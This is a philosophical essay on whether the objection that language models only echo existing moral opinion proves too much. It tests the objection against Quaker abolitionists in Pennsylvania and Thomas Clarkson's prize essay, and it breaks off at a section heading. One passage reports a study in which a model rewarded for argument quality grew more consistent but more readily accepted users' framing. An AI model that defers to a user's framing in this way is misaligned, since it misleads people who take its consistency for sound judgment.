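# Does the circularity objection to AI moral insight prove too much?

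## The objection, and the reply that it would rule out human reformers too

Large language models learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. People now ask them about relationships, illness, religion and work, and the answers often contain moral advice. Some philosophers hope that AI systems might go beyond sound conventional advice and notice moral mistakes that almost everyone still makes, much as a few people in the eighteenth century condemned slavery while most of their neighbours accepted it.

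According to the circularity objection, a system trained on existing moral opinion can only reproduce that opinion, and so cannot improve on it. One reply is that this would seem to rule out human reformers too. Abolitionists and early advocates for animals also learned their morals from the people around them, yet they moved beyond what they had learned. Whether the comparison succeeds depends on what the reformers had to work with and whether a language model has the same.

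### How a language model comes by moral opinions

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word). The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually follows more probable next time. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text. Developers don't separate out the moral material, so the training text includes sermons, court reports, memoirs and forum arguments along with recipes and physics textbooks.

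Post-training shapes how the model behaves. People write sample answers, or people or another program rate the model's own, and developers adjust the model towards answers that score well. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) lists the usual steps as pretraining, instruction tuning (practice on requests paired with good responses) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (adjustment towards answers that people prefer). These steps turned out to be enough for at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning, though many researchers had expected moral competence to need something more elaborate, such as a moral theory written in code.

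Human opinion therefore enters twice, through the writers of the training text and through the raters. Without the raters, the writers' opinions would still remain. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) studies a method for having a pretrained model label moral cases without human labels, but whatever the model draws on to do this came from the pretraining text.

### The objection in premises

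With that in place, the objection runs as follows:

1. The general premise: whatever is formed only by a body of moral opinion cannot improve on that opinion.
2. The premise about models: a language model's moral output is formed only by existing moral opinion, namely that of the people who wrote its training text and the people who rated its answers.
3. Therefore a language model cannot improve on existing moral opinion.

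The argument is valid, but few authors state it this bluntly, and those who come close do so for rather different reasons.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, of the University of Edinburgh, compares AI to a mirror. In her inaugural lecture there, *In a Mirror, Dimly*, she likens a language model's learning algorithm to the polished glass, its training data to the light that falls on the glass, and its answers to the image. A reflection of a flame does not burn, and on her account a reflection of thought does not think. She argues that AI mirrors "point backward in time" because they hold only the patterns of what people have already produced, and this is the part of the comparison that bears on moral improvement. She made the same point to the magazine New Humanist in autumn 2024. Smith and Bakiner (2025), in their review of her 2024 book *The AI Mirror*, quote her description of AI as "literally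 built to conserve the patterns of the past".

Vallor anticipates the reply that these systems often surprise their users. Developers build some randomness into the choice of each word, and a setting called temperature raises or lowers it. In her view, a higher temperature only draws on a wider spread of the same historical data, so the result is a slightly wilder guess that is still just as much a product of the past.

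Vallor's evidence is weaker than her conclusion requires. She asked language models for styles of art that nobody has yet invented, and they proposed bio-sculpture and multi-sensory art, which artists have been making for years. When she asked a GPT model for stories nobody has yet written, it offered variations on familiar themes. Most people would probably have done no better. Hudson (2025), in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, a critical review of the book, makes the related point that human learners also go from limited input to cases outside it. A child who hears colour words applied to a few objects then applies them correctly to new ones. Saying that a model extends the patterns in its data may therefore be accurate without distinguishing the model from a person.

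A more exact argument concerns Delphi, a system that Liwei Jiang and colleagues built to pass moral judgment on short descriptions of situations. They trained it on about 1.7 million judgments by crowd workers. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) reports that it was impressively able to handle situations outside that collection. Delphi labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong.

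Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, ask what would follow if training of this kind worked perfectly. The training data pair each situation *s* with an annotator's judgment *j*. Training searches for a probability distribution *p* that minimizes −Σ log *p*(*j* | *s*), which shrinks as the model gives more probability to the judgments the annotators made. At best, then, *p* will match the distribution of answers a pollster would get by asking the same population about the same situations. The model could be expected only to mimic those people at the time they answered. (Where the source datasets record who the annotators were, they were overwhelmingly white and American.) Delphi's success with new situations doesn't refute this, because a system can apply an opinion to a new case without correcting the opinion.

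Talat and colleagues also object to treating the average view as the right one. Averaging works for some questions, as when visitors to a contest guessed the weight of an ox and the mean of their guesses was very close to the true weight. But hostility to Roma people is common in much of Europe, in some areas among the majority, and a model trained on crowd judgments could inherit it. Talat and colleagues attribute the difference to the nature of morality, which has no objective measure to check answers against. A simpler explanation may be enough. On factual and moral questions alike, averaging works well when people err in different directions and badly when most of them err in the same direction. Prejudice against Roma is an error that most sources share, so averaging them does not remove it.

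To show how far moral opinion can shift, Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill on beliefs that a later age finds absurd, and from which nobody at the time could be free without "an extraordinary effort of genius and courage". Mill allows that some people did get free, so growing up among the beliefs of an age does not make improvement impossible for a human being. Talat and colleagues therefore need a reason why training on those beliefs should make it impossible for a machine. Their reason is that societies revise their ethics through debate and dissent, as they did over slavery, and a system that predicts verdicts lacks the agency to take part. This argument fits Delphi, which only returned verdicts, better than it fits present-day chatbots, which at least produce arguments and respond to objections.

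Rivelli (2025), in *The Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle*, goes further and calls the autonomous discovery of ethics from data "fundamentally hopeless". His main ground is David Hume's point that statements about what is the case do not by themselves yield a conclusion about what ought to be. Rivelli argues that training on works of ethics doesn't get round this, even though they are full of "oughts", because a model treats the sentence "lying is wrong" as a fact about which words tend to follow which. Where the texts contain rival moral theories, nothing in them settles which one to follow, so somebody has to choose from outside. He also draws on the no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning, which show that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all conceivable tasks. Every useful method therefore contains assumptions suited to its task, and in ethics, he argues,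 such assumptions carry moral weight.

Even if all of this is right, it supports less than the circularity objection needs. Rivelli concludes that humans must intervene somewhere, but a model could still take a principle its makers chose and derive from it a better verdict than theirs. The Humean part of his argument also seems to apply more widely than he intends. A child hears adults declare that lying is wrong, but the fact that they declare it is, strictly, a fact about adults. If such facts cannot give a machine an "ought", it is unclear what else could give the child one.

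The psychologist Ben Kenward and the philosopher Thomas Sinclair sometimes agree with these writers, but they make a different kind of argument. In *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* (2021), they argue that building the current moral consensus into machines will tend to fix it in place. People trust machines whose judgments match their own, so companies have a reason to build in prevailing values. People also like to hand over hard decisions; even some non-religious Jews ask rabbis to decide medical dilemmas for them. Those who let a machine make their moral decisions are then less open to human campaigners who might have changed their minds. Kenward and Sinclair compare the likely outcome to rules in English employment law that date from the days of "master and servant" and have proved hard to change.

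This is a forecast about markets and habits, and they admit that little direct evidence bears on it, since few machines were making moral decisions when they wrote. It also doesn't rest on the general premise, because they assume engineers could build a machine with values ahead of its time. They worry that the engineers would have no mandate to choose those values for everyone, and that people resent moral instruction from those who seem to claim moral superiority, especially from a machine. They grant that such machines might sometimes help.

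Researchers who want AI to assist moral progress also take the objection seriously. *ProgressGym* (2024), a project on learning from historical moral change, identifies the emergence of new moral concepts, as opposed to the strengthening of existing ones, as a key challenge for its own data-driven approach.

### Proving too much

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. The standard example is a medieval reply to Anselm of Canterbury, who argued that God is the greatest conceivable being, that a being which exists is greater than one which does not, and that God therefore exists. Gaunilo, a Benedictine monk, replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of the greatest conceivable island. Since nobody believes in the island, something in the reasoning must be wrong. Gaunilo could show this without saying which step was at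 fault, but he did not show that God does not exist.

The proves-too-much reply does the same to the circularity objection, except that it picks out the faulty step:

1. If the general premise is true, then nobody formed only by a culture's moral opinion could improve on that opinion.
2. Abolitionists and early advocates for animals were formed only by their cultures' moral opinion.
3. Some of them improved on it.
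4. Therefore the general premise is false.

The claim that some reformers improved on their cultures requires a definition of "improve", preferably one that does not depend on whether moral truth is objective. We can say that a view improves on a body of opinion when it corrects something that people count as a mistake after reflection and with fuller information. People who believe in objective moral facts can take "mistake" to mean a false belief, while those who think morality rests on human attitudes can take it to mean a failure by standards that members of the culture would accept if they thought harder and knew more. Both will count the rejection of slavery as an improvement.

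Writers on moral progress have found similar ways to stay neutral. Kenward and Sinclair offer a "Minimal Principle", which counts a change in a community's values as progress if it leads members to behave in ways that make catastrophic, large-scale suffering substantially less likely, without a corresponding rise in human rights violations. They present this as a sufficient condition for progress, not a necessary one. *Bounded Morality* (2026), which treats moral thinking as a computation with limited resources, measures progress against whichever fixed moral objective one endorses. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell sensibly distrust any account with a fixed list of contents, because people make mistakes about what morality demands.

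The philosopher Federico Bina distinguishes morally desirable change from progress in morality itself. A fall in the price of sugar might close a slave plantation, which would be desirable, without changing anyone's moral views. Buchanan and Powell draw a similar line in the first part of their book, *What Is Moral Progress?*, reserving moral progress in the fullest sense for changes that improve people's moral capacities or come about through their use. The circularity objection concerns this fuller sort of progress, and it leaves open that a machine could bring about desirable changes by other means, such as lowering the price of sugar.

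### What the reply refutes, and what it leaves open

The argument depends mostly on the phrase "formed only by", which has to mean the same thing in the objection and in the reply.

The objection assumes that anything formed only from existing moral opinion cannot improve on it, and that language models are formed this way. "Formed only from existing moral opinion" could mean that all of someone's moral starting points came from the surrounding culture. Human reformers fit that description reasonably well, and some of them improved on what they had received, so on this reading the general premise is false. The phrase could also mean that nothing except moral opinion ever went in: no facts about the world, no reports from people who had suffered, no practice in reasoning, nothing seen or felt. No reformer fits that description, so reformers cannot refute the general premise on this stricter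 reading. But a language model does not obviously fit it either, since its training text includes autobiographies, anatomy textbooks, parliamentary evidence and works of logic, which contain a great deal besides moral opinion. The stricter reading therefore makes the premise about models doubtful.

So the reply refutes the version of the general premise that people usually find persuasive, on which "it only learned from us" is enough to settle the question. It does not show that a language model can do what the reformers did. Some people raised among slaveholders turned against slavery, but it doesn't follow that anything else exposed to the same opinions could. A defender of the objection can also replace the general premise with a narrower one, for instance that whatever learns only from text cannot improve on the moral opinion in that text. Abolitionists are not counterexamples to this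 premise, since none of them learned only from text. But it needs its own argument, because the general premise can no longer support it.

A related argument tries to make a positive case that AI could have moral insight. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog notes that people seem to know many things they cannot verify, including answers to some hard philosophical questions. Evolution selected for reproduction rather than philosophical knowledge, and a general capacity to reason developed as a means to that end. The essay argues that whatever lets people know such things "can plausibly be mimicked". Developers might do better than evolution, since they can aim directly at good thinking. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that the world could in principle build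 AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

This goes beyond the proves-too-much reply and is riskier. The reply requires only that some reformers improved on their cultures. The essay also requires that the human capacity, whatever it is, can be copied, and its author admits that the analogy is not conclusive. The author takes seriously the possibility that some moral knowledge requires consciousness. Another doubt, which bears more directly on circularity, is that reasoning may only make a set of beliefs more coherent, so a system with bad starting points could end up more consistent but just as wrong. The author is also reassured that models pick up many human intuitions from their training data. A believer in the circularity objection would hardly find that reassuring, since models pick up mistaken intuitions the same way.

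### Three versions of the objection

The word "cannot" in the objection's conclusion admits more than one reading, and the reformers bear very differently on each.

The impossibility version of the objection holds that a system trained on existing moral opinion can never reach a moral view better than its sources. Vallor and Rivelli come closest to this position, as do Talat and colleagues, who call such systems "at best capable of approximating" the judgments of the people they learned from. This version is the boldest and the easiest to refute, because one clear counterexample is enough.

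The unreliability version of the objection grants that such a system may sometimes do better than its sources, but denies that it will do so dependably. The comparison with human beings is much weaker against this version, because people don't dependably do better than their sources either. Most people who grew up in slaveholding societies, for example, accepted slavery. An argument proves too much only if it implies something false, and this implication about people is true. *Bounded Morality* similarly warns that directly imitating human judgments risks reproducing the limits of human thinking.

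According to the recognition version of the objection, even if a system did improve on its sources, nobody could tell its improvements from its errors. Some recent evidence supports this worry. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that researchers rewarded for the quality of its moral arguments. The model committed to verdicts more readily and held them more steadily when the order of presentation changed, but its moral judgment did not improve, and it accepted the user's framing more often. Anyone who took its consistency as a sign of insight would have been misled. Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, arguing that people can generally recognise better philosophy than they can produce. The history of eugenics suggests how much the recognition problem can matter, since its advocates also broke with received opinion and were wrong.

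A defender of the objection who accepts that some reformers improved on their cultures can reply in two ways. The first is to argue that moral insight from a model would be unreliable or hard to recognize, rather than impossible. That is a respectable position, but it gives up the claim that a model can *only* return what went in. The question is then no longer one of principle, but of how often models do better and how anyone would check. The second is the disanalogy reply, that human reformers had a source of moral insight which models lack, so the objection applies only to models.

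Vallor gives the disanalogy reply in its most ambitious form. She borrows the idea of "auto-fabrication", or self-making, from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. People choose how much of the past to carry forward, and they use this power when they invent new politics or press new moral claims. She thinks only humans have it. But "the power to press new moral claims" comes close to restating what needs explaining. To know whether a machine could have this power, we have to know what it consisted of in the people who used it. Smith and Bakiner bring out a more definite answer in her book, that machines have no lived experience and so no grasp of what their data represent. Talat and colleagues offer another answer, which is debate and the agency to take part in it.

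Hudson doubts that models are shut out of the exchange of reasons. Vallor's own definition, which she adopts from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, requires participants to be able to justify what they say, and language models seem to Hudson able to do this. His other example, ELIZA, is less convincing. This 1960s chatbot turned users' remarks back into questions and gave some people a strong sense that it understood them, but a program can give that impression without justifying anything.

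It is hard to decide between these positions in general terms, because "what the reformers had" was not one thing. A reformer might have inferred a conclusion from principles the neighbours already accepted, learned facts they did not know, listened to people they ignored, felt something they had not felt, or been pushed into a position by a quarrel. Some of these sources of insight leave a full record in writing and others may not. The way to find out is to take particular reformers, and particular machines, and ask three things about each:

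1. What did the culture's texts already contain? If the new view was already in print somewhere, or followed from principles that nearly everyone professed, then a system trained on those texts had the materials in front of it.
2. What else did the reformer or the system draw on, beyond those texts?
3. Could a system trained on text have that further thing, either outright or through somebody's written account of it?

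## Quaker abolitionists in colonial Pennsylvania

The Quakers of colonial Pennsylvania are a good first case because they were a community of slaveholders who came to forbid slaveholding and kept written records as they did. Quakers, formally the Religious Society of Friends, are a Protestant movement that began in England in the mid-seventeenth century. They believe God can guide any person directly, and they refuse to swear oaths or fight in wars. Each congregation does its business in a monthly meeting. Hard questions can go from there to the district's quarterly meeting, and then to a yearly meeting for the whole region.

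Slavery came to Pennsylvania almost as early as the Quakers did. *John Woolman's Intersecting Testimonies against Enslavement, Colonialism and the Rum Trade* (Jean Soderlund, 2023) describes how the ship *Isabella* brought 150 Africans to Philadelphia in 1684 and local residents bought them within days. A year later William Penn, the colony's Quaker founder, told his steward to buy slaves rather than indentured servants, because he could hold slaves for life.

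### From the Germantown protest to the ban of 1776

On 18 April 1688, four Dutch and German Quakers in Germantown, near Philadelphia, signed a protest against "the traffic of men-body". The introduction to John-Charles Duffy's edition of the *Germantown Protest* (2021) describes it as the first anti-slavery document from the British colonies that became the United States. Their community had come to Pennsylvania for religious freedom and found English Quakers there holding Africans as slaves. The four signatories asked anyone who believed Christians had a right to do this to explain why.

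The monthly meeting passed the four men's protest to the quarterly meeting, which thought the matter too weighty to decide and sent it on to the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting. In September the Yearly Meeting declined to give a judgment because the question had "so general a relation to many other parts", according to the minute quoted in Mueller's *Early Protests*. The protest was then forgotten until 1844. Most Quakers in Philadelphia owned enslaved people when the four men wrote it, according to the historian Katharine Gerbner, whom The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) consulted.

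Over the next decades the Yearly Meeting discouraged the slave trade without punishing anyone for taking part. In 1696 Cadwalader Morgan, a Welsh-born minister, explained why he did not feel free to buy a slave. Some of his reasons were practical. He might have to punish the man, or worry about leaving him at home with women. The Yearly Meeting responded by advising members not to encourage the import of more Africans. In 1729 Quakers in Chester, Pennsylvania, asked for a stricter policy on buying slaves. Two quarterly meetings in New Jersey supported them, but Soderlund found that opposition from one monthly meeting there was enough to block the change.

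Benjamin Lay, a former sailor who stood a little over four feet tall, arrived in Philadelphia in 1732 and was much harder to put off. One winter Sunday he stood outside a meeting house with his right leg and foot bare in the snow. When people warned him that he would make himself ill, he replied that they had no such pity for the half-clothed slaves in their fields. His book, *All Slave-Keepers That Keep the Innocent in Bondage, Apostates*, has 1737 on its title page but came out in 1738, and Lay dated a passage near the end May of that year. According to HistoryNet, he went to the Yearly Meeting on 19 September 1738 wearing a soldier's coat and carrying a sword and a hollowed-out book. *Celebrating Benjamin Lay (died on this day 265 years ago)* (2024) relates that he had hidden a bladder of red pokeberry juice in the book. He ran the sword through it and spattered the slaveholders with what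 looked like blood.

John Woolman of New Jersey worked more quietly. He visited slaveholders in their homes and insisted on paying for any work enslaved people did for him. He drafted an essay against slavery in 1746 and published it in 1754 as *Some Considerations on the Keeping of Negroes*. That year the Yearly Meeting sent out a letter condemning slavery. Its arguments were so close to Woolman's that a modern editor of his journal credits him with writing it. Kaharas, in *Some Considerations*, points out that the minutes don't name Woolman among those who drafted or signed the letter. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia teacher who shared Woolman's views, was a delegate to that meeting. Benezet later collected traders' and travellers' accounts of West Africa, and his tracts influenced the English campaigner Thomas Clarkson.

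In 1758 the Yearly Meeting first penalised members for buying or selling slaves. Sottile, in *The Act of Manumission*, describes the decision as a compromise: these members could no longer help lead the meeting, and committees would visit slaveholders to persuade them. The full bans came later, on buying and selling in 1774 and on holding slaves in 1776, though popular accounts sometimes date expulsion for slave trading to 1758. By 1784 every yearly meeting in North America had forbidden its members to hold slaves.

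William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which *Celebrating Benjamin Lay* quotes, estimates that 70 per cent of the Yearly Meeting's leaders owned people between 1681 and 1705, and only 10 per cent between 1754 and 1780. Changed minds may not explain all of this fall. The second period includes the 1758 penalties and the 1776 ban, and the meeting may also have chosen new leaders who did not own slaves. Many ordinary members remained unpersuaded. Christian History Institute's *Seeking freedom* notes that in the 1760s most Quaker slaveholders in the areas around Philadelphia left for other churches rather than free anyone.

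### An argument from shared premises

Quaker critics of slavery argued mostly from things that Quaker slaveholders already believed. Their commonest argument used the Golden Rule, from the Gospel of Matthew. In steps, it runs:

1. We should treat all people as we would want them to treat us.
2. "All people" includes people of every descent and colour.
3. None of us would want to be seized, sold abroad and separated from our families.
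4. Therefore we should not do this to Africans, or pay others to do it.

No Quaker could openly reject the first premise. George Fox, the movement's leading founder, had supported the second in the 1670s, when he told slaveholding Quakers in Barbados that Christ died for Black and Native people as well as for whites. The Germantown signatories supported the third by recalling that sailors feared any strange ship, in case it was Turkish and the crew sold them into slavery. This fear showed that Europeans already objected to slavery when the slaves were European.

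The argument has a gap, because a convict doesn't want to go to prison either, yet few people think the Golden Rule forbids prisons. The signatories saw this and made an exception for "evildoers". Several defenders of slavery tried to put Africans under a similar exception. One popular defence was that Africans descended from Ham, whose son Noah curses to be a servant in the Book of Genesis. Woolman answered in the second part of *Some Considerations on the Keeping of Negroes* (1762) that this would exclude innocent people from the ordinary rules of justice. Others traced Africans to Cain, who killed his brother. Woolman replied, as Sottile recounts, that according to the Bible, Cain's descendants had all died in the Flood.

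A second argument relied on Quakers' agreement that stealing was wrong and that nobody should knowingly buy stolen goods. The signatories had heard that slavers brought most Africans over against their will and had stolen many of them, so anyone who bought such a person was sharing in a theft. Ralph Sandiford, who published against slavery in 1729, added that paying twenty pieces of silver for Joseph did not excuse the men who bought him from his brothers. The argument depended on a fact from outside scripture, how the captives came to be for sale, but this was common knowledge in a port that received slave ships.

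Defenders could answer that the captives were prisoners of war. European lawyers had long held that the victor in a just war could enslave prisoners rather than kill them. Most Christians could take this defence seriously, but it was awkward for Quakers, who refused to fight. Lay, in *All Slave-Keepers That Keep the Innocent in Bondage, Apostates*, asked how people could refuse to carry arms, or to pay those who did, and then buy "the Plunder, the Captives". By buying captives, they endorsed the war and encouraged the next one. He also noted that slaveholders kept the captives' children in slavery, though the children had not been captured in any war. These arguments leave a Quaker buyer with little defence, because he is either buying stolen goods, if the captives were kidnapped, or rewarding a war that Quakers believe nobody should have fought.

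The Germantown signatories also asked whether pacifist masters would take up the sword against slaves who rose up and fought for their freedom. They believed that some would.

The slaveholders' own views are harder to establish. Lay has them confess that they "can't disprove" a word of Sandiford's book, but he wrote that speech as satire. Their official conduct is better evidence. In 1688 the Yearly Meeting declined to judge the protest and did not dispute its reasoning. When the Quaker overseers who vetted publications condemned Lay's book, they complained of its "gross Abuses" against members and the Society. *Scripture, Silence, and Institutional Power*, a paper for a November 2026 conference, argues that biblical cases against slavery had long circulated among Quakers and that control of the press can explain the delay. From 1718 the overseers screened manuscripts for anything likely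 to cause contention, and by the 1740s at least five of the seven overseers were slaveholders. This silence about the arguments doesn't prove that the slaveholders had no answer to them, since some may have feared a split. William Burling, a Quaker critic of slavery whose 1718 address Lay reprinted, also feared one.

Inference from accepted principles was therefore a real source of insight here, and an unusually open one, because readers could check each step without trusting the author. This matters for the recognition version of the objection, which holds that nobody could tell a system's moral improvements from its errors. A Quaker of 1700 could have tested the Golden Rule argument against beliefs he already held, whoever or whatever had produced it.

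People who find a contradiction in their beliefs can still correct it in the wrong direction. The slaveholders could have restored consistency by deciding that the Golden Rule covered only Christians, or only Europeans. Bentham's Bulldog raised this worry, that reasoning may only make a set of bad beliefs more coherent. In this case, though, the texts suggested which belief to give up. Quakers had justified their own claim to toleration in universal terms, and the signatories relied on this when they argued that a place which allowed liberty of conscience should also allow liberty of the body. Freeing his slaves would cost a Quaker money, but rejecting the universal principle would have meant giving up a good part of his religion.

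### What Lay and Woolman had besides the texts

Lay had seen far more of slavery than most of his readers. From 1718 he and his wife Sarah kept a shop in Barbados, where starving people came to trade, beg and sometimes steal. When the Lays threw rotten food into the street, people fought over it. Lay knew of a barrel maker whose master whipped his slaves every Monday morning to keep them afraid. The barrel maker hanged himself on a Sunday night. Lay also confessed that he had sometimes beaten people he caught stealing, and that it still grieved him.

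Lay's own account makes it doubtful that Barbados gave him an insight no book could have. Seeing slavery up close seems to have hardened more people than it converted. Thousands of white people in Barbados saw every day what Lay saw and went on as before. Sarah once came upon a naked man hanging in a Quaker household, with a pool of blood beneath him, and the family explained that he had run away for a day or two. Lay says that living among slaveholders had begun to make him like them, and Sarah feared the same for herself.

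Firsthand experience of slavery wasn't necessary to recognise that it was wrong. Burling wrote that he had recognised the evil of slavery before he was twelve, and Lay connected this with the talk at that time of English and Dutch people enslaved by the Turks. If Lay is right, Burling reached his conclusion by comparing two things he had heard about. The four men of Germantown saw slavery in Pennsylvania, but the reasons they gave were hearsay, scripture and the fears of sailors. Lay's experience in Barbados probably made him persistent, and it certainly gave his book its detail.

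Woolman's formative experience was writing a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. In his journal he describes working as a young man, in the early 1740s, for a shopkeeper who had sold her and told him to write the bill while the buyer, an elderly Quaker, waited. Woolman wrote it, but he told both men that he thought slaveholding inconsistent with Christianity, and he later felt he should have asked to be excused. When another Quaker asked him to draw up a similar document, he refused. Quakers in the World's *Eliminating Slavery amongst Quakers* recounts that in 1756 a dying neighbour wanted Woolman to write a will leaving a young slave to one of his children, and Woolman persuaded him to free the slave instead.

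The bill of sale doesn't seem to have taught Woolman anything new. He objected while he was writing it, so he must already have had the belief, or at least the beginnings of it. The request turned a general question about slavery into a decision about one woman, which he had to make within minutes. His grandfather had faced such a decision before him. Soderlund found that the grandfather's will of 1742 freed a woman named Maria and left her furniture, a cow and some chickens, and that Woolman witnessed it. Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* (1958) gives too little weight to the people around Woolman when it credits the 1758 decision to one man's troubled conscience.

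Both men also belonged to a group that was used to dissent. Quakers had gone to prison in England for their beliefs, and they thought God might require any member to speak against the majority. This probably helps explain why organised opposition to slavery appeared among Quakers earlier than in larger churches. It can't explain why Lay opposed slavery when his Quaker neighbours did not.

A system trained on text could have some of what Lay and Woolman had. It could learn from Lay's book what he saw in Barbados, as his readers did, and learn about the Quaker tradition of dissent from sermons and journals. It would not have Lay's memory of the people he had whipped, or Woolman's discomfort in front of his employer, though the evidence that either man needed these to reach his conclusion is weak. Language models also write documents on request, so one could receive much the same request that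 Woolman did.

### Why so few drew the conclusion

Sandiford and Lay had both published the argument against slavery by the time Woolman began writing. A system trained on Quaker writings up to 1746 would have found the conclusion stated outright, along with every premise behind it. To reach the conclusion of the earlier Germantown protest, a system would have needed to infer more, but not much more. Fox had already urged slaveholders in Barbados to free people after a term of years, and the Quaker missionary William Edmundson had condemned slavery. This counts against the impossibility version of the objection, because if the better view followed from what the community professed, a system that could draw inferences from those professions could have reached it.

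A system trained, like Delphi, to give the majority's moral verdict would have told a Philadelphia Quaker in 1700 that he could keep his slaves. To do better, it would have had to reason from the community's principles to conclusions that most of its members had not drawn.

The obvious reply is that nearly everyone in Pennsylvania had the same principles and did not conclude from them that slavery was wrong. If the principles were enough, there should have been hundreds of abolitionists like Benjamin Lay. So perhaps the few who reached that conclusion had something else, and perhaps a model would lack it.

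More people concluded that slavery was wrong than the public record suggests. On his deathbed in 1750, Woolman's father Samuel said that the oppression of Black people had always troubled him, yet his public part in the cause seems to have been encouraging his son's work. Six slaveholders died in Woolman's township during the 1740s, and four of them freed at least one person. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, reports the historian Christopher Brown's similar finding that most people in eighteenth-century Britain sensed on some level that slavery was wrong, but few did anything about it. To the extent that this is right, the reformers differed from their neighbours more in courage or persistence than in insight. Courage and persistence decide whether a society changes, but the circularity objection is about insight.

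It can't be the whole answer. Some Quakers opposed slavery on grounds that fell well short of equality. Gerbner notes that other critics in 1688 thought Black people did not belong in their families or communities, and Morgan was partly worried about trouble at home. Other Quakers defended slavery sincerely, as far as anyone can tell. Lay describes slaveholding ministers who were generous, honest in business and kind to the sick. He thought long custom "hides" a sin and seems to take away the guilt.

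Money is the other obvious explanation. Sottile estimates that the share of wealthy Philadelphians who held slaves fell from 60 to 50 per cent between 1730 and 1750, while slaveholding rose sharply among craftsmen, for whom one extra worker could turn a small profit into a good one. Her figures need some caution, since the later wills she uses don't record religion, but the pattern is what one would expect if people found the argument against slavery easier to accept when it cost them less. The Germantown signatories were recent arrivals who worried about what friends in Europe would think of them, and they had less invested in local slaveholding. Still, some Quakers who had no slaves to lose did not become abolitionists. Lay complains that they dined with slaveholders and told him not to be so censorious.

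If custom, money and the wish for a quiet life kept most Quakers from concluding that slavery was wrong, the few who did reach that conclusion may not have needed an extra source of insight. They may have needed only weaker obstacles, or a push to overcome them. On this account, the Quakers give the disanalogy reply less support than its defenders might hope, because a language model owns no slaves and has no social standing to protect.

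However, a model learns from people who had both, and the text contains their excuses as well as their principles. The text is also a selection, since the overseers decided what Quakers could print with the Society's approval. The Germantown protest, the clearest statement of the case against slavery from seventeenth-century Pennsylvania, stayed in a file for more than a century and a half. The training data of a system trained on everything the colony had printed by 1750 would have included the Golden Rule many times, but not the protest.

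## Thomas Clarkson's prize essay, and models trained only on old text

Benjamin Lay and John Woolman had both lived among enslaved people before they published anything against slavery. Thomas Clarkson, who became the chief investigator of the British campaign against the slave trade, came to the subject mainly through books, while competing for a university prize. This makes him one of the reformers most like a system that learns from text.

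### An essay for a prize

Cambridge University held yearly Latin essay contests for its recent graduates, and Clarkson had won one in 1784. The 1785 question, *Anne liceat invitos in servitutem dare?*, asked whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. Clarkson was twenty-five and heading for a career in the church. He later wrote in his *History of the Rise, Progress, and Accomplishment of the Abolition of the African Slave-Trade* (1808) that he had known nothing about the subject and had wanted only literary honour.

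Clarkson had a few weeks to write the essay. He read the papers of a dead friend who had worked in the slave trade and questioned some officers who had been in the West Indies, but this didn't give him enough material. Then he saw a newspaper advertisement for *Some Historical Account of Guinea* (1771) by Anthony Benezet, the Philadelphia Quaker teacher, and hurried to London to buy it. He writes that he found "almost all I wanted" in it. He then went on to the traders' and travellers' reports that Benezet had used.

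Clarkson had expected to enjoy inventing arguments, but the facts kept him awake, and he kept a candle burning at night so he could get up and write down his thoughts. He won first prize. On the ride back to London he tried to persuade himself that his essay could not be true, but the more he considered the authorities behind it, the more he believed them. Near Wades Mill in Hertfordshire he sat down by the road and concluded that, if the essay was true, somebody ought to put an end to the slave trade.

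Clarkson wrote this account more than twenty years later, after Parliament had abolished the British slave trade, and a sudden conversion makes a good opening for a history of the campaign. We have only his word for what he felt in 1785, but it is well established that he won the contest, published the essay in English in 1786 and gave up a career in the church for the campaign.

Clarkson's conversion was limited. He doesn't say that he had ever defended slavery, only that he was ignorant of it, so his reading gave him a firm view where he had hardly had one. Forming a view is easier than giving one up, as a Quaker slaveholder would have had to do.

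### The examiner and the books

Clarkson knew that Peter Peckard, the university's vice-chancellor, who set the question, had already condemned the slave trade in a sermon to the university. Partly for that reason, he took the question to be about the African trade, though it doesn't mention Africa. So he had a fair idea of which answer his examiner would welcome before he started. Developers put a language model in a similar position when they adjust it towards the answers raters prefer.

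Clarkson may have begun by writing what Peckard wanted to read, but if he had only wanted the prize, he would have had no reason to spend the following years on the subject.

Clarkson's reading is a bigger problem for the parallel. Benezet was an abolitionist, and according to its title page, his book includes extracts from other writers on slavery, among them the English campaigner Granville Sharp. Clarkson did not have to work out that the trade was wrong, because he could read it in his main source. If "existing moral opinion" means everything that anybody had written, he returned an opinion that was already there, as the circularity objection would predict. But he improved on what most people in England accepted in 1785, and critics of machine ethics often mean existing opinion in that sense, as Talat and colleagues did when they objected to treating the average view as the right one.

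On the second meaning, the question is why Clarkson sided with Benezet when the trade had plenty of defenders in print. Benezet's witnesses are probably part of the answer. Jean Barbot had traded in slaves himself, Willem Bosman had been a senior official of the Dutch West India Company on the Gold Coast, and Francis Moore had worked for the Royal African Company. None of them wrote to end the trade, so when they described raids and wars that supplied it with captives, a reader had more reason to believe them than to believe a campaigner. Clarkson's second thoughts on the road to London were about how far he could trust his authorities. A system trained on the same books would have the same clues about what each writer had an interest in saying.

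Clarkson also grieved over what he read, and a model may have nothing comparable. By his account, though, the facts caused his distress, and he went back to his sources to check whether it was justified. His grief explains why he acted on his conclusion more than how he reached it.

### Muster rolls, sailors and the *Brookes*

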